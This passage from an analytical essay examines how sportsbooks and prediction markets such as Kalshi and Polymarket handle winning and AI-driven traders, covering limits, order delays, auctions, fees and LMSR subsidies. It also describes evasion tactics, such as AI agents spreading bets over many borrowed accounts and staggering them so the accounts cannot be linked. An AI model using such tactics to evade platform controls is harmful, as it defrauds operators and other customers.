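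British law lets betting firms decide whether to limit customers who win. Rhodes notes that a bookmaker has no duty to serve everyone, and that discrimination law protects characteristics such as race but not success at betting. The law firm Wiggin argues in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* that restricting a customer without giving a reason isn't necessarily unfair, provided the bookmaker has warned that restrictions are possible.

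Massachusetts was the first American state to require sportsbooks to tell customers why they have been limited. Under a rule that took effect on June 1, 2026, a sportsbook must notify a customer within 48 hours of imposing a limit, give a specific explanation and identify the markets affected. It must send another notice each time it lowers the limit, and must also notify customers it limited before the rule began (Edelstein, 2026, *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*).

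The first notices weren't very specific. Fanatics told customers that their behavior matched "a network of restricted users", according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. DraftKings sent several people notices containing the same garbled phrase, "indicative of indicative of", which suggests a template (Edelstein, *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited*, 2026). Fanatics also failed to notify 132 customers it limited between July 29 and September 7 (Mullan, *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*, 2026).

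Some sportsbooks reportedly closed accounts instead of sending notices. The commission responded that the rule covers limits but not closures, according to the news site Parameter. Nobody has published a count, so it is unclear whether closures increased because of the rule. Closures are also common in Britain, where the rule doesn't apply. Bookmakers there closed about half of the accounts they restricted in 2024.

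More specific notices would help honest customers, but they would also help anyone running AI agents through many accounts, because the agents could learn from each notice how one of them had been detected. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring sportsbooks to tell the customer what type of behavior led to the limit and give the exact thresholds only to the regulator.

### Bookmakers that learn from winners

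A few bookmakers accept winning bettors instead of limiting them. Pinnacle advertises a "Winners Welcome" policy and high limits (SBC News, *Pinnacle launches interactive ‘Betting Tools’*, 2017), and Edelstein names Circa and Prime as American firms that publish their limits and honor them. Joe Brennan Jr. of Prime told the Massachusetts hearing that sharps "are working for us, in a way". He gave the example of Patriot League college basketball, where a large early bet from an expert shows Prime that its odds are wrong.

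Whether this pays depends on who else bets. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.95 on each team, but team A actually has a 55 percent chance of winning. A sharp bets $1,000 on A, with an expected profit of (0.55 × 1.95) − 1, or 7.25 percent. Recreational bettors then stake $10,000, split evenly between the teams. Customers who compare odds across bookmakers stake another $10,000, all of it on A if the odds stay at 1.95. Assume these customers split their bets evenly if the bookmaker learns from the sharp and changes its odds to 1.77 on A and 2.17 on B.

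| Bookmaker's policy | Sharp | Customers who compare odds | Recreational bettors | Bookmaker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone and keep the odds | −$72.50 | −$725 | +$250 | −$547.50 |
| Accept everyone and correct the odds | −$72.50 | +$250 | +$250 | +$427.50 |
| Accept only recreational bettors | $0 | $0 | +$250 | +$250 |

The sharp's bet is well worth $72.50 to a bookmaker that wants business from customers who compare odds. A bookmaker that serves only recreational bettors would earn $250 with or without the correction, so it gains nothing by paying for the information. It can leave its odds slightly wrong or copy someone else's.

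### If every venue excluded AI traders

A bookmaker that excludes sharps can copy the odds at Pinnacle or Betfair at little cost, but only while such venues pay to learn from sharps by taking their bets. If every venue, including Pinnacle, Betfair and Kalshi, excluded AI traders, bookmakers would have no better price to copy. The closing odds would reflect only what the bookmakers' own analysts and the remaining customers knew.

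Closing line value would also become a worse test. It would pick out people who bet early on what the bookmakers later came to believe, whether or not the bookmakers were right. Bookmakers would then be less able to recognize the AI traders they were trying to keep out.

Bookmakers that limit winning accounts could replace some of the lost information by running AI forecasting systems themselves or buying forecasts. They could then correct their odds without losing money to AI traders. But they still wouldn't get information that people hold privately, such as the Bezos family's plans for the Super Bowl. Someone who sells forecasts also has less at stake than someone who bets on them, unless the contract penalizes errors.

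Winning accounts are unlikely to be banned everywhere, because exchanges earn fees from winners as well as losers. Networked's *A view from the Pinnacle* says sharps want low margins, no bans and no limits, and considers whether prediction markets might attract them. If bookmakers exclude AI traders, these traders will probably move to exchanges, where other customers will face more adverse selection. Bookmakers' odds could remain quite accurate, but mostly because bookmakers would copy the exchanges' prices.

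### Sorting customers instead of excluding them

American stock markets separate many ordinary customers from informed traders without banning anyone. Retail brokers send most of their customers' orders to trading firms called wholesalers instead of to an exchange. Because ordinary customers seldom know anything the wholesalers don't, wholesalers can afford to fill their orders at slightly better prices than those on the exchange. Wholesalers often pay the brokers for these orders.

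But the comparison with the exchange's prices can be misleading, because removing these customers makes those prices worse. Take a market with 90 recreational bettors and 10 AI traders who estimate a 64 or 36 percent chance on contracts priced at 50 cents. By the spread formula given earlier, the spread is 10 percent of 28 cents, or 2.8 cents. If a wholesaler takes 60 of the recreational bettors, AI traders make up a quarter of the remaining traders, and the exchange's spread rises to 7 cents. The wholesaler could then charge its customers a 6-cent spread and truthfully advertise it as better than the exchange's, even though those customers used to pay 2.8 cents. Competition between wholesalers could push the 6 cents toward zero, so what customers pay depends on how many wholesalers there are and whether brokers choose the cheapest.

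Sorting also takes away money that would pay for research. When a wholesaler handles recreational bettors' orders, it keeps what they lose or returns it to the bettors and brokers, so informed traders on the exchange earn less. In Kyle's model, this makes the exchange's price less accurate.

Prediction markets may be starting to develop something similar. According to Straight to the Point's *Take It To The Limit*, the broker Robinhood has begun offering its customers contracts from its own exchange, Rothera, to reduce its reliance on Kalshi. Customers traded about $2.1 million in one weekend, nearly all of it on baseball. Owning an exchange gives Robinhood more control over whom its customers trade with, though it doesn't mean that the firm separates them from sharps. One could look for signs of this by comparing the spreads for the same game on Rothera and Kalshi. If Rothera's were consistently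 narrower despite its smaller size, its market makers would probably be facing fewer informed traders.

Someone who wants a forecast should generally use the price from the venue where the sharps trade, even if its spread is wider.

### Whether limits can work against AI agents

A limit applies to an account, but someone other than the account holder may be choosing the bets. In August 2026, the podcaster Bill Simmons said on his show that he had bet on his FanDuel account through an acquaintance in Massachusetts. *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that he had given his login to his daughter's boyfriend. FanDuel told the commission that the matter involved 22 bets worth $21,800, and the commission has ordered a hearing. This is a single case, and it concerned the bettor's location rather than his skill. But FanDuel voided the bets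 only after he had discussed them publicly, so another person can evidently use an account for a while without the sportsbook stopping it.

An AI agent could use many accounts. Suppose it has a 3 percent edge and places 300 bets of $1,000 a week. With one account, it reaches the 30 bets needed in the earlier example in less than a day, with an expected profit of $900. If it spreads its bets evenly over 100 customers' accounts, each takes ten weeks to reach 30 bets, and their combined expected profit by then is $90,000.

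The agent would need 100 people willing to lend it their accounts, and sportsbooks look for groups like this. A sportsbook that links the accounts can pool their bets and notice the pattern within a day. Fanatics' rules, reproduced in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Packet 5.21.24 OPEN* (2024), allow it to treat a group that uses several accounts to get around its payout limits as one customer. The agent could make the accounts harder to link by placing their bets at different times, but the later bets would often get worse odds.

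A sportsbook might also mistake customers acting independently for a syndicate. If thousands of people ask the same AI model which team to back, many of them will make the same bet soon after the same piece of news. Even though they didn't coordinate, their bets would cost the sportsbook just as much as a syndicate's if the model is good enough to win.

This would undermine the assumption behind stake factors that some customers are sharp and most aren't. A recreational bettor could become a sharp one day by switching on an agent, and go back to betting on a favorite team the next. The bookmaker would have to judge each bet instead of each customer, or lower the maximum bet for everyone. It could also offer fewer markets. At the 2024 hearing, a Massachusetts commissioner suggested cutting back on live bets, and operators replied that this would reduce their revenue and the state's tax revenue.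 New York's racetracks restrict how fast anyone can bet in the final minutes, so they don't have to identify sharps.

Small limits also deter software less than people. A 3 percent edge on a $20 bet is worth 60 cents, which wouldn't repay a person for even a few minutes' work. An agent that finds 300 such bets a week would expect to make $180, and would profit if its computing cost less than that.

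Bookmakers could benefit from letting limited AI traders make these small bets. A $20 bet shows which side the AI favors as clearly as a $1,000 bet does, and the bookmaker can adjust its odds in response. This works best when the AI already has a forecast made for another venue. If good research on a market costs $60, as in the earlier Kyle example, no trader will pay for it to earn 60 cents on such a small bet. An operator that wants AI traders to research its markets has to let them bet enough to earn back that cost. It can still use the replay test described earlier to identify and act against accounts that only exploit odds that are slow to update.

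## Setting fees, delays and quotes against faster traders

Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have less reason than bookmakers to limit sharps, but they need to keep the market makers who lose money to sharps. They try to keep them by changing how quickly orders execute and what fees each side pays.

### How a fast trader takes an outdated offer

Suppose a contract on an interest-rate cut is worth 50 cents, and a market maker offers to sell 1,000 contracts at 51 cents and to buy 1,000 at 49. A weak jobs report then raises the chance of a cut to 64 percent. The market maker's software needs 200 milliseconds, a fifth of a second, to read the report and cancel the offer. A rival's software needs 100, so the rival buys all 1,000 contracts at 51 cents. After Kalshi's fee, its expected profit per contract is:

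64 − 51 − 1.75 = 11.25 cents

The market maker loses 13 cents per contract, or $130, to this latency arbitrage. It earns 1 cent per contract from ordinary customers, so it needs 13,000 contracts of ordinary trading to recover the loss. If it expects only 5,000 between one such report and the next, it has to quote a distance h on either side of 50 cents, where:

5,000 × h = 1,000 × (14 − h), so h ≈ 2.3 cents

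The spread rises from 2 cents to about 4.7, and ordinary customers pay the difference. In return, the price reaches 64 cents a tenth of a second sooner. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing these races, and the cost is passed on through the spread.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured such races on the London Stock Exchange, using 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. These messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost each race, while ordinary market data show only who won. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20 percent of trading volume.

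The average race was worth about half a tick, but together the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17 percent, and that the races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

*An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* (Yang, 2026) found that mispricings within a single basketball market on Polymarket, a prediction market platform, disappeared in a median of 3.6 seconds. One such mispricing is when two teams' contracts cost less than a dollar together. The true median is probably lower. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) explains that snapshots of each market were typically 3.6 to 5.5 seconds apart, so a mispricing that lasted half a second could appear to last much longer.

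### Delaying orders that accept an offer

Betfair gives slower customers time to cancel their bets by waiting before it matches any new bet placed during a game. The wait is usually 1 to 9 seconds and sometimes as long as 12. Bet Angel's *Why is there a delay when placing bets?* (2023) quotes Betfair's explanation that being able to cancel unmatched bets when something happens encourages customers to offer more bets.

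In the jobs-report example, a delay of 150 milliseconds would be enough. The rival's order would arrive after 100 milliseconds and execute after 250, by which time the market maker would have canceled. The delay needed depends on how far the market maker lags behind the fastest trader. Two programs that read the same Bitcoin price feed may be a few hundredths of a second apart, but a courtsider can be a second or two ahead of everyone else, so sports markets need longer delays.

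According to Polymarket's documentation, the exchange holds an order that would accept an existing offer, checks it again when the delay ends, and matches it with whatever offers remain. One version of the documentation gives the delay on sports as one second. Polymarket has changed the delay on short-term crypto contracts several times. Traders noticed that Polymarket had removed an earlier delay of 500 milliseconds without announcing it, according to an article on the crypto exchange MEXC's website. Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) records that a later delay of 250 milliseconds dropped to 50 on August 17, 2026, and rose to 150 on September 4, but gives no reason for either change.

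A delay can help fast traders if it lets them cancel waiting orders. A program can submit an order, watch the news for a quarter of a second, and withdraw the order if the news goes the wrong way. This gives the program a free option at the market maker's expense. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that from June 5, 2026, Polymarket rejected cancellations during the delay.

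A delay this short barely affects someone who uses the price as a forecast. It may affect an ordinary customer more, because an offer on the screen can disappear before the customer's order reaches it. If many orders fail when there has been no news, market makers are probably using the delay to back out of trades they should have honored, and the exchange should shorten it. If market makers still lose money in the first second after each trade, the delay is too short.

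Crypto.com makes customers wait three seconds when they bet on the outcome of a game but exempts its market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). The delay protects market makers' offers. But if the exemption also covers orders that accept someone else's offer, market makers can use their head start against customers who post offers. Delaying every order that accepts an offer, whoever sends it, avoids this problem.

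### Trading in periodic auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, instead of executing each order as it arrives. They compared the prices of S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. A typical gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011 because trading had become faster, but the profit from each gap had hardly changed.

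Auctions reduce the value of speed in two ways. Suppose the exchange in the jobs-report example holds an auction every second. The market maker lags by 100 milliseconds, so it fails to cancel only if the news reaches traders at a moment when the next auction falls inside that gap:

100 ÷ 1,000 = 10 percent of the time

Even then, the market maker may lose little. If three AI traders have all read the report and each wants 1,000 contracts, they have to outbid one another for the 1,000 on offer. Their bids raise the auction price to about 64 cents, which the market maker receives even though it offered to sell at 51. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) describes this as a shift from competition on speed to competition on price.

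An auction every second would barely affect anyone who reads the price, and for an election six months away even an hourly auction might be acceptable. Delay matters more during a basketball game, when even a minute-old price is useless. Auctions could fail in a thin market if too few people take part in each one, and the operator would then see the price jump back and forth between auctions without any news. Traders may also wait until the last moment to hide their intentions, as computer teams do in racing pools.

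Stock exchanges have mostly kept continuous trading. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites Budish and his coauthors, who attribute this to the money exchanges make by selling faster access. It also cites Wah and Wellman, who found that gathering orders into auctions made trading more efficient even apart from its effect on latency arbitrage. A prediction market that doesn't sell speed has less to lose by trying auctions, although it would give up the fees that fast traders pay.

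### Charging traders who accept offers

A fee on accepting an offer makes races over small price changes unprofitable. With quotes of 49 and 51 cents and a fee of 1.75 cents, a trader gains by accepting an offer only if news moves the contract's value by more than 2.75 cents from the 50-cent midpoint. The fee works well for a short Bitcoin contract, whose value changes slightly many times a minute. It does much less to deter races after a jobs report that moves the value by 14 cents.

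Polymarket introduced its first such fees in January 2026, on contracts about whether a cryptocurrency's price would rise or fall over 15 minutes. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes them as an attempt to neutralize latency arbitrage. The fee was highest, at 1.56 percent, for contracts priced at 50 cents. By the end of March, it covered most categories. Dune, a blockchain data company, puts the revenue at $24 million in three months.

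Polymarket now calculates its fee with Kalshi's formula, but replaces Kalshi's 7 percent with a different percentage for each category. It changed most of these percentages on November 20, 2026. The table shows the fee on a 50-cent contract under the old and new schedules.

| Polymarket category | Before November 20 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 5 and 15 minutes | 1.75 cents | 1.25 cents |
| Other crypto | 1.75 cents | 0.25 cents |
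| Elections | 1.00 cent | 1.25 cents |
| Sports | 1.25 cents | 1.25 cents |
| Economics, weather | 1.25 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Geopolitics | None | None |

The fee makes prices less accurate as forecasts because it leaves small errors uncorrected. With the same 2-cent spread, the price of an economics contract could be wrong by up to 2.25 cents under the old fee schedule before anyone could profit by accepting an offer, and by up to 1.25 cents under the new one. Prices for inflation and unemployment contracts may therefore have become slightly more accurate, and election prices slightly less accurate.

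The new schedule also refunds part of the fee to customers who accept many offers. The highest tier gets back 60 percent, which could reduce the fee on a 50-cent election contract from 1.25 cents to half a cent. An AI agent that trades hundreds of markets is much more likely to reach that tier than someone who bets on one election. The recreational bettors whom market makers want to trade with may therefore pay the highest rates.

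*Polymarket-v1 Database* makes the best attempt to measure the effect of Polymarket's fees, comparing categories that acquired fees in January, February and March 2026. Spreads widened by about 0.8 cents after the fees began. Trading also became more one-sided, as one would expect if casual bettors left and better-informed traders stayed, but that trend had started before the fees. The paper also describes some of its statistical results as implausibly strong. The median spread by the same measure was only 0.67 cents in 2025 and 0.78 in 2026, so an increase of 0.8 seems too large, though it is more believable that spreads widened by some amount.

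Spreads widened again when Polymarket replaced its trading system on April 28. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) found an average increase of about 36 percent, whereas average spreads had narrowed on all 21 comparison dates. The switch also erased every standing offer, and spreads changed about as much in markets without fees as in markets with them, so the new system's fees may not have contributed to the widening.

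Neither study measured what fast traders earned before and after. *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset that matches short Polymarket crypto contracts with prices on the exchange Binance, found that simulated trades lost money after fees and other trading costs. This is weak evidence that the fees work, because the model behind those trades was slightly less accurate than Polymarket's price (a Brier score of 0.165 against 0.163).

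### Paying traders who post offers

An exchange can pass part of the fee to market makers, the traders who post offers. When Polymarket started charging fees, it gave market makers all of the money for the first three days and 20 percent in the following week. Since November 20, the share has depended on how much a market maker trades. The top tier receives 15 percent, and those with less than $200,000 in weighted volume over 30 days receive nothing.

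These payments are small compared with the losses from a race. Fifteen percent of a 1.25-cent fee is about 0.19 cents. In the jobs-report example, the market maker would collect that on 6,000 contracts, about $11 in total, while losing $130 to the faster trader. Such a rebate could attract more market makers to quiet markets, but it can't make up for the lack of a delay in fast ones.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) gives a reason to pay market makers before they leave. In its model, AI agents trade in the same direction, and a uniform fee gives none of them a reason to trade against the crowd. A rebate to market makers brings in traders who will take the other side. In one numerical example, market makers leave once the capital following the crowd reaches 0.51 on the model's scale, and they return only after it falls below 0.21. An exchange that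 waits for them to leave would therefore have to reduce that capital much further to get them back than it would have to keep them.

Kalshi charges market makers in some markets instead. The charge used to be a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent longshot. On July 1, 2025, according to InGame, it became a quarter of the fee for accepting an offer, or 1.75% × price × (1 − price). This cut the charge sharply on longshots but raised it to 0.44 cents on 50-cent contracts, where market makers usually face the most uncertainty.

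Kalshi also recruits market makers who accept obligations. Its *Initial Market Maker Program*, filed with its regulator and due to run from March 2024 to March 2026 unless extended, required them to quote designated contracts during specified hours. This requirement keeps quotes available when market makers would rather withdraw, but they will want something in return for the extra losses.

### Betfair's charges on its biggest winners

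Betfair has charged successful customers directly. Its Premium Charge, introduced in 2008, took up to 20 percent of a customer's profits, counting commission already paid. In 2011 Betfair raised the maximum to 60 percent for customers who had won more than £250,000 over their lifetime. In January 2025 it replaced the charge with an Expert Fee based on profits over the previous 52 weeks, with a top rate of 40 percent.

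A charge on profits leaves smaller errors in the price than a fee on each trade. Someone with a one-cent edge still gains by trading if she keeps 60 percent of the profit, but a 1.75-cent fee would stop her. However, a charge on profits can deter traders from doing research in the first place. In the Kyle example, five AI traders entered a market where research cost $60 each. If the exchange takes 40 percent of their trading profits, only four can cover that cost, and the share of variance that the price leaves unexplained rises from a sixth to a fifth. If it takes 60 percent, only two can, and the unexplained share rises to a third.

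The charge also fails to distinguish among a market maker who posts accurate odds, a researcher and a program that takes outdated offers, since all pay the same rate on the same profit. Market makers still can't withdraw outdated offers before faster programs take them, so they have no reason to narrow their spreads. An exchange would know the charge was too high if its most profitable customers moved elsewhere and its prices a week before events became less accurate.

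### How market makers protect themselves

Market makers don't have to wait for the exchange to change its rules. In the jobs-report example, offering 1,000 contracts at a time required a spread of about 4.7 cents. If ordinary trading stays the same, smaller offers allow narrower spreads:

| Contracts offered at a time | Break-even spread |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 cents |
| 500 | 2.5 cents |
| 250 | 1.3 cents |

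A narrow spread can hide a fall in the number of contracts on offer. A customer who wants 1,000 contracts might be able to buy only 250 at the advertised price, and a manipulator needs less money to move the price. An operator should track both the spread and the number of contracts available within a few cents of the midpoint.

Market makers can also withdraw when they expect news. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) describes how they sharply reduce their offers near the end of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts if the result is still too close to call. They could do the same a minute before an inflation release. Anyone checking the price then might see only the last trade, which could be badly out of date.

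Market makers can stay in the market longer when they can cancel orders quickly. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) points out that cancellations wait in the same queue as other orders, so market makers quote wider spreads and smaller amounts if that queue gets long after news. Polymarket raised its limit on cancellations from an average of 5 a second per customer over ten minutes in May 2025 to 200 by June 2026. It also tries to cancel all of a market maker's orders about 10 seconds after the market maker's software stops responding, if the market maker uses the exchange's optional monitoring signal.

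AI can help market makers as well as the faster traders they face, much as automation did on the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. A market maker that can read a jobs report in 50 milliseconds would win the race in the earlier example even if the market imposed no delay. One with a better estimate of the outcome can also profit from the contracts it holds. *Who Aggregates Information?* studied 738,393 trades in Bitcoin contracts over about a day and found that regular market makers earned 91.4 percent of their profit when contracts settled and the rest by buying and selling beforehand.

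Market makers that use learning algorithms may compete less than people expect. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2022), Colliard, Foucault and Lovo simulated market makers that learned what to quote by trial and error while some of their customers had inside information. The algorithms learned to protect themselves from informed customers, as Glosten and Milgrom's theory predicts. They also charged more than the competitive price, though by less when more of them competed.

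An algorithm can end up overcharging without conspiring with its rivals. If it tries selling at 51 cents instead of 53 and loses 49 cents to an informed customer, it may stop trying 51, even though that price would have been profitable over thousands more trades. Language models that can reason about why they lost might avoid this mistake, or they might work out that high prices benefit everyone who quotes them.

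An operator can tell overcharging from adverse selection by checking how the price moves after each trade:

Market maker's profit per contract = half the spread − average move against it

Suppose the spread is 6 cents, so the market maker earns half of that, 3 cents, on each trade before the price moves. If the price then moves an average of 2.8 cents against the market maker over the next hour, most of the spread covers losses to better-informed traders. A delay may help if those losses come in the first second. If the price moves by only half a cent, the market maker keeps 2.5 cents, and the operator should recruit competing market makers instead.

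Readers can treat a wide spread as a warning that a price is less accurate, but only when comparing similar contracts. In *OpenMarket*'s crypto data, prices with a spread of about 1 cent had a Brier score of 0.162, while those with a spread of at least 1.5 cents scored 0.185 (lower is better). *Polymarket-v1 Database* found that wider spreads went with better forecasts across different kinds of markets. It suggests this is because obscure markets have wide spreads but attract specialists.

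### Fast traders and better forecasters

These rules were mostly designed for traders who are a fraction of a second ahead. Suppose instead that there is no jobs report, and an AI trader concludes after a day of research that a contract everyone else values at 50 cents is worth 64. The rest of the market will take a week to agree, and the market maker still sells at 51. The table compares this trader's expected profit per contract with the fast trader's, applying one rule at a time and no other fees.

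| Rule | 100 milliseconds faster | Better estimate for a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 cents | 13 cents |
| 150-millisecond delay | None | 13 cents |
| Auction every second | About zero if rivals bid | 13 cents if no rival agrees |
| Fee of 1.75 cents | 11.25 cents | 11.25 cents |
| 40 percent charge on profits | 7.8 cents | 7.8 cents |

The delay fails against the better forecaster because the market maker has nothing to react to in those 150 milliseconds. Even a one-day delay wouldn't help unless someone else did the same research. The market maker can only raise its price as the AI buys or improve its own forecast.

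An exchange that wants accurate prices shouldn't try to take away the second trader's profit, since that profit pays for information nobody else has. Delays and auctions suit it better than high fees or charges on winners, because they mostly remove the reward for speed and leave the reward for research. If they work, the replay test described earlier should show a fall in profits that depend on trading within the first second, but not in profits that survive a day's delay. Market makers will still lose money to the better forecasters, and will stay only if other customers or the exchange cover those losses.

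## Paying for accurate prices when recreational bettors leave

On Kalshi, the customers whose losses pay the better forecasters are probably mostly people betting on sports.

### Who loses the money now

Sports contracts and parlays made up about 85 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, according to data cited by Chernikova. Finance and economics together made up less than 1 percent. On one September weekend, parlays made up 61 percent of $4.89 billion in volume, and about half of parlay volume came from combinations of 11 or more bets (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*).

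These figures exaggerate the amount of money at stake because they count every contract at its $1 face value. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reports that long-shot parlays made up 38 percent of the $3.01 billion volume on a record day, but that buyers staked only $4.1 million on them. The buyers therefore paid an average of about a third of a cent per contract, and nobody could have won more than $4.1 million from them.

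Recreational bettors' net losses are a better measure of the money available to sharps. *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) reports the total for Kalshi. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes New York City Council findings that individual users in the city lost $52.5 million between January 1 and November 1, while institutions there made large gains. Users aged 18 to 20 accounted for about 17 percent of the individual losses but only about 4 percent of the trading. Kalshi's lawyer has said the company would consider barring people under 21 from sports contracts, which would protect them but also remove some of the losses that sharps profit from.

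These losses can keep market makers in business even when some customers have inside knowledge. Bartlett and O’Hara looked at Kalshi markets about a single company or person that ended in No. Customers who had bought Yes lost $18.22 million to the people posting offers, who in turn lost $11.97 million to customers who had bought No. Bartlett and O'Hara give the condition for market makers to stay, where *a* is the informed share of trading:

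Spread income + (1 − a) × overpayment by the uninformed ≥ a × loss to the informed

Suppose a market maker earns 1 cent per contract from the spread, gains another 3 cents when an uninformed customer overpays, and loses 40 cents when a customer is informed. It breaks even when 9.3 percent of trading is informed. If uninformed customers stop overpaying, it breaks even at 2.5 percent. Recreational bettors could therefore harm a market without leaving it, by asking an AI whether a price is fair before they bet. There is no sign of this so far on Kalshi, where customers' overpayment in these markets grew through early 2026.

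### Why important questions attract little money

Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argues that liquid markets on most important topics will not exist without subsidies. It divides traders into savers, gamblers and sharps. Savers stay away because prediction markets only move money from losers to winners, whereas shares and bonds can be expected to grow in value. Gamblers want quick results on events they already follow. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match under way at a minor tournament in Naples. Sharps have little reason to trade if everyone else in the market is also a sharp, and fully rational sharps might not trade with each other at all.

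The article was too pessimistic about growth. It was written when only ten Kalshi contracts had more than $100,000 in volume, and it predicted little expansion even if every legal obstacle disappeared. But most of the growth that followed came from sports, where its theory predicts gamblers will go.

Asterisk found that some useful topics attract money without a subsidy. It counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, with a total volume of $3.8 billion, and 196 markets on tariffs, with $144 million. Less dramatic subjects attracted far less. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged $8,000 each in volume. The price in one of them implied a 3 percent chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021. The Omicron variant arrived shortly afterward, and cases exceeded that number.

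Hedgers could replace some of the gamblers. Works in Progress doubts that many such hedgers exist, because companies usually care about a law's effect on prices, which they can already hedge, rather than the law itself. The early evidence mostly supports this. John Conlon of the brokerage Greenlight Commodities told Chernikova that he first offered Kalshi contracts to power and gas companies, expecting at least a small trial trade, but none made one. His first trade was for a hedge fund exposed to California's carbon auction, and Greenlight had about five active parties when he spoke.

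Kalshi may find more hedgers by letting customers propose their own markets. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes documentation for contracts on the weather at a chosen place and time, which market makers would price on request. Someone organizing an outdoor wedding might willingly pay more than fair odds for a contract on rain. The extra money would fund good local weather forecasts, but it wouldn't help with questions that matter only a little to each of millions of people.

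For such questions, somebody can pay for the information directly. Digital Money Box's *Vitalik Warns Prediction Markets Are ‘Cursed,’ Pushes Hedging to Replace Fiat* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, names these information buyers, along with hedgers and naive traders, as people who can fund a market by losing money. The LMSR, the automatic formula introduced earlier, sets a fixed limit on how much such a buyer can lose.

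### How the LMSR turns a subsidy into a price

The LMSR keeps count of the contracts it has sold. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* gives its cost function, which for a yes/no question is:

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold, and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. A customer pays whatever amount her purchase adds to C. The price of the next small fraction of a Yes contract is:

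Price of Yes = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Before any contracts are sold, the price is 50 cents. The larger b is, the less a purchase moves the price. If b is $400, buying 162 Yes contracts costs $89 and raises the price to 60 cents. If b is $10,000, the same purchase raises it to only 50.4 cents.

The sponsor's maximum loss follows from the cost function. Before any trades, C is b × ln 2. If the event happens, the sponsor pays out y dollars, having collected C − b ln 2 from customers:

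Sponsor's loss = y − C + b ln 2

C is always greater than y because the formula also includes the No term, so the loss can't exceed b ln 2, or about 0.69b. The same argument applies if the event doesn't happen. With b at $400, the sponsor can lose at most $277.

Now suppose a trader moves the price from q to p by buying Yes. Subtracting what she pays from what she receives gives her profit:

If the event happens: b × ln(p/q)  
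If it doesn't: b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is the correct probability, her expected profit is:

b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in brackets is the relative entropy of p from q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the price is already right. Both formulas also hold if she lowers the price by buying No.

Under the LMSR, a trader who bets once does best by moving the price all the way to her own estimate, because she pays for each contract at the price in force when she buys it. Kyle's insider stopped halfway because the market maker filled the whole order at a single price, which got worse as the order grew.

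*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that market scoring rules, such as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), act as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a simple scoring rule when there are few. With a single AI trader, the LMSR simply pays that trader according to how much its forecast improves on the opening price.

### How much accuracy a subsidy buys

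Suppose an AI agent can research a question for $8 and the market opens at 50 percent. If the correct probability is 52 percent, the relative entropy is 0.0008, and b must be about $10,000 for the agent to earn back its $8. If the correct probability is 60 percent, the relative entropy is 0.0201, and b only needs to be about $400. The last column shows the maximum loss if research costs $60, as in the earlier Kyle example.

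| Correct probability | b needed at $8 | Sponsor's maximum loss at $8 | Maximum loss at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $40,000 | $27,700 | $208,000 |
| 52% | $10,000 | $6,930 | $52,000 |
| 55% | $1,600 | $1,110 | $8,300 |
| 60% | $400 | $275 | $2,070 |

The required subsidy falls in proportion to the cost of research. But for probabilities near 50 percent, halving the error that a sponsor wants to remove quadruples the subsidy, because the relative entropy is roughly twice the square of the error. AI could therefore make large errors cheap to correct while small ones remain expensive.

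In a Works in Progress example that closely matches the last row, a contract costs 50 cents, and buying $100 worth moves the price to 60 cents, which the trader thinks is fair. The article concludes that a few dollars of profit isn't worth a person's time. With b at $400, the trader would spend $89 for an expected profit of about $8, which is enough for an AI agent whose research costs less than the profit.

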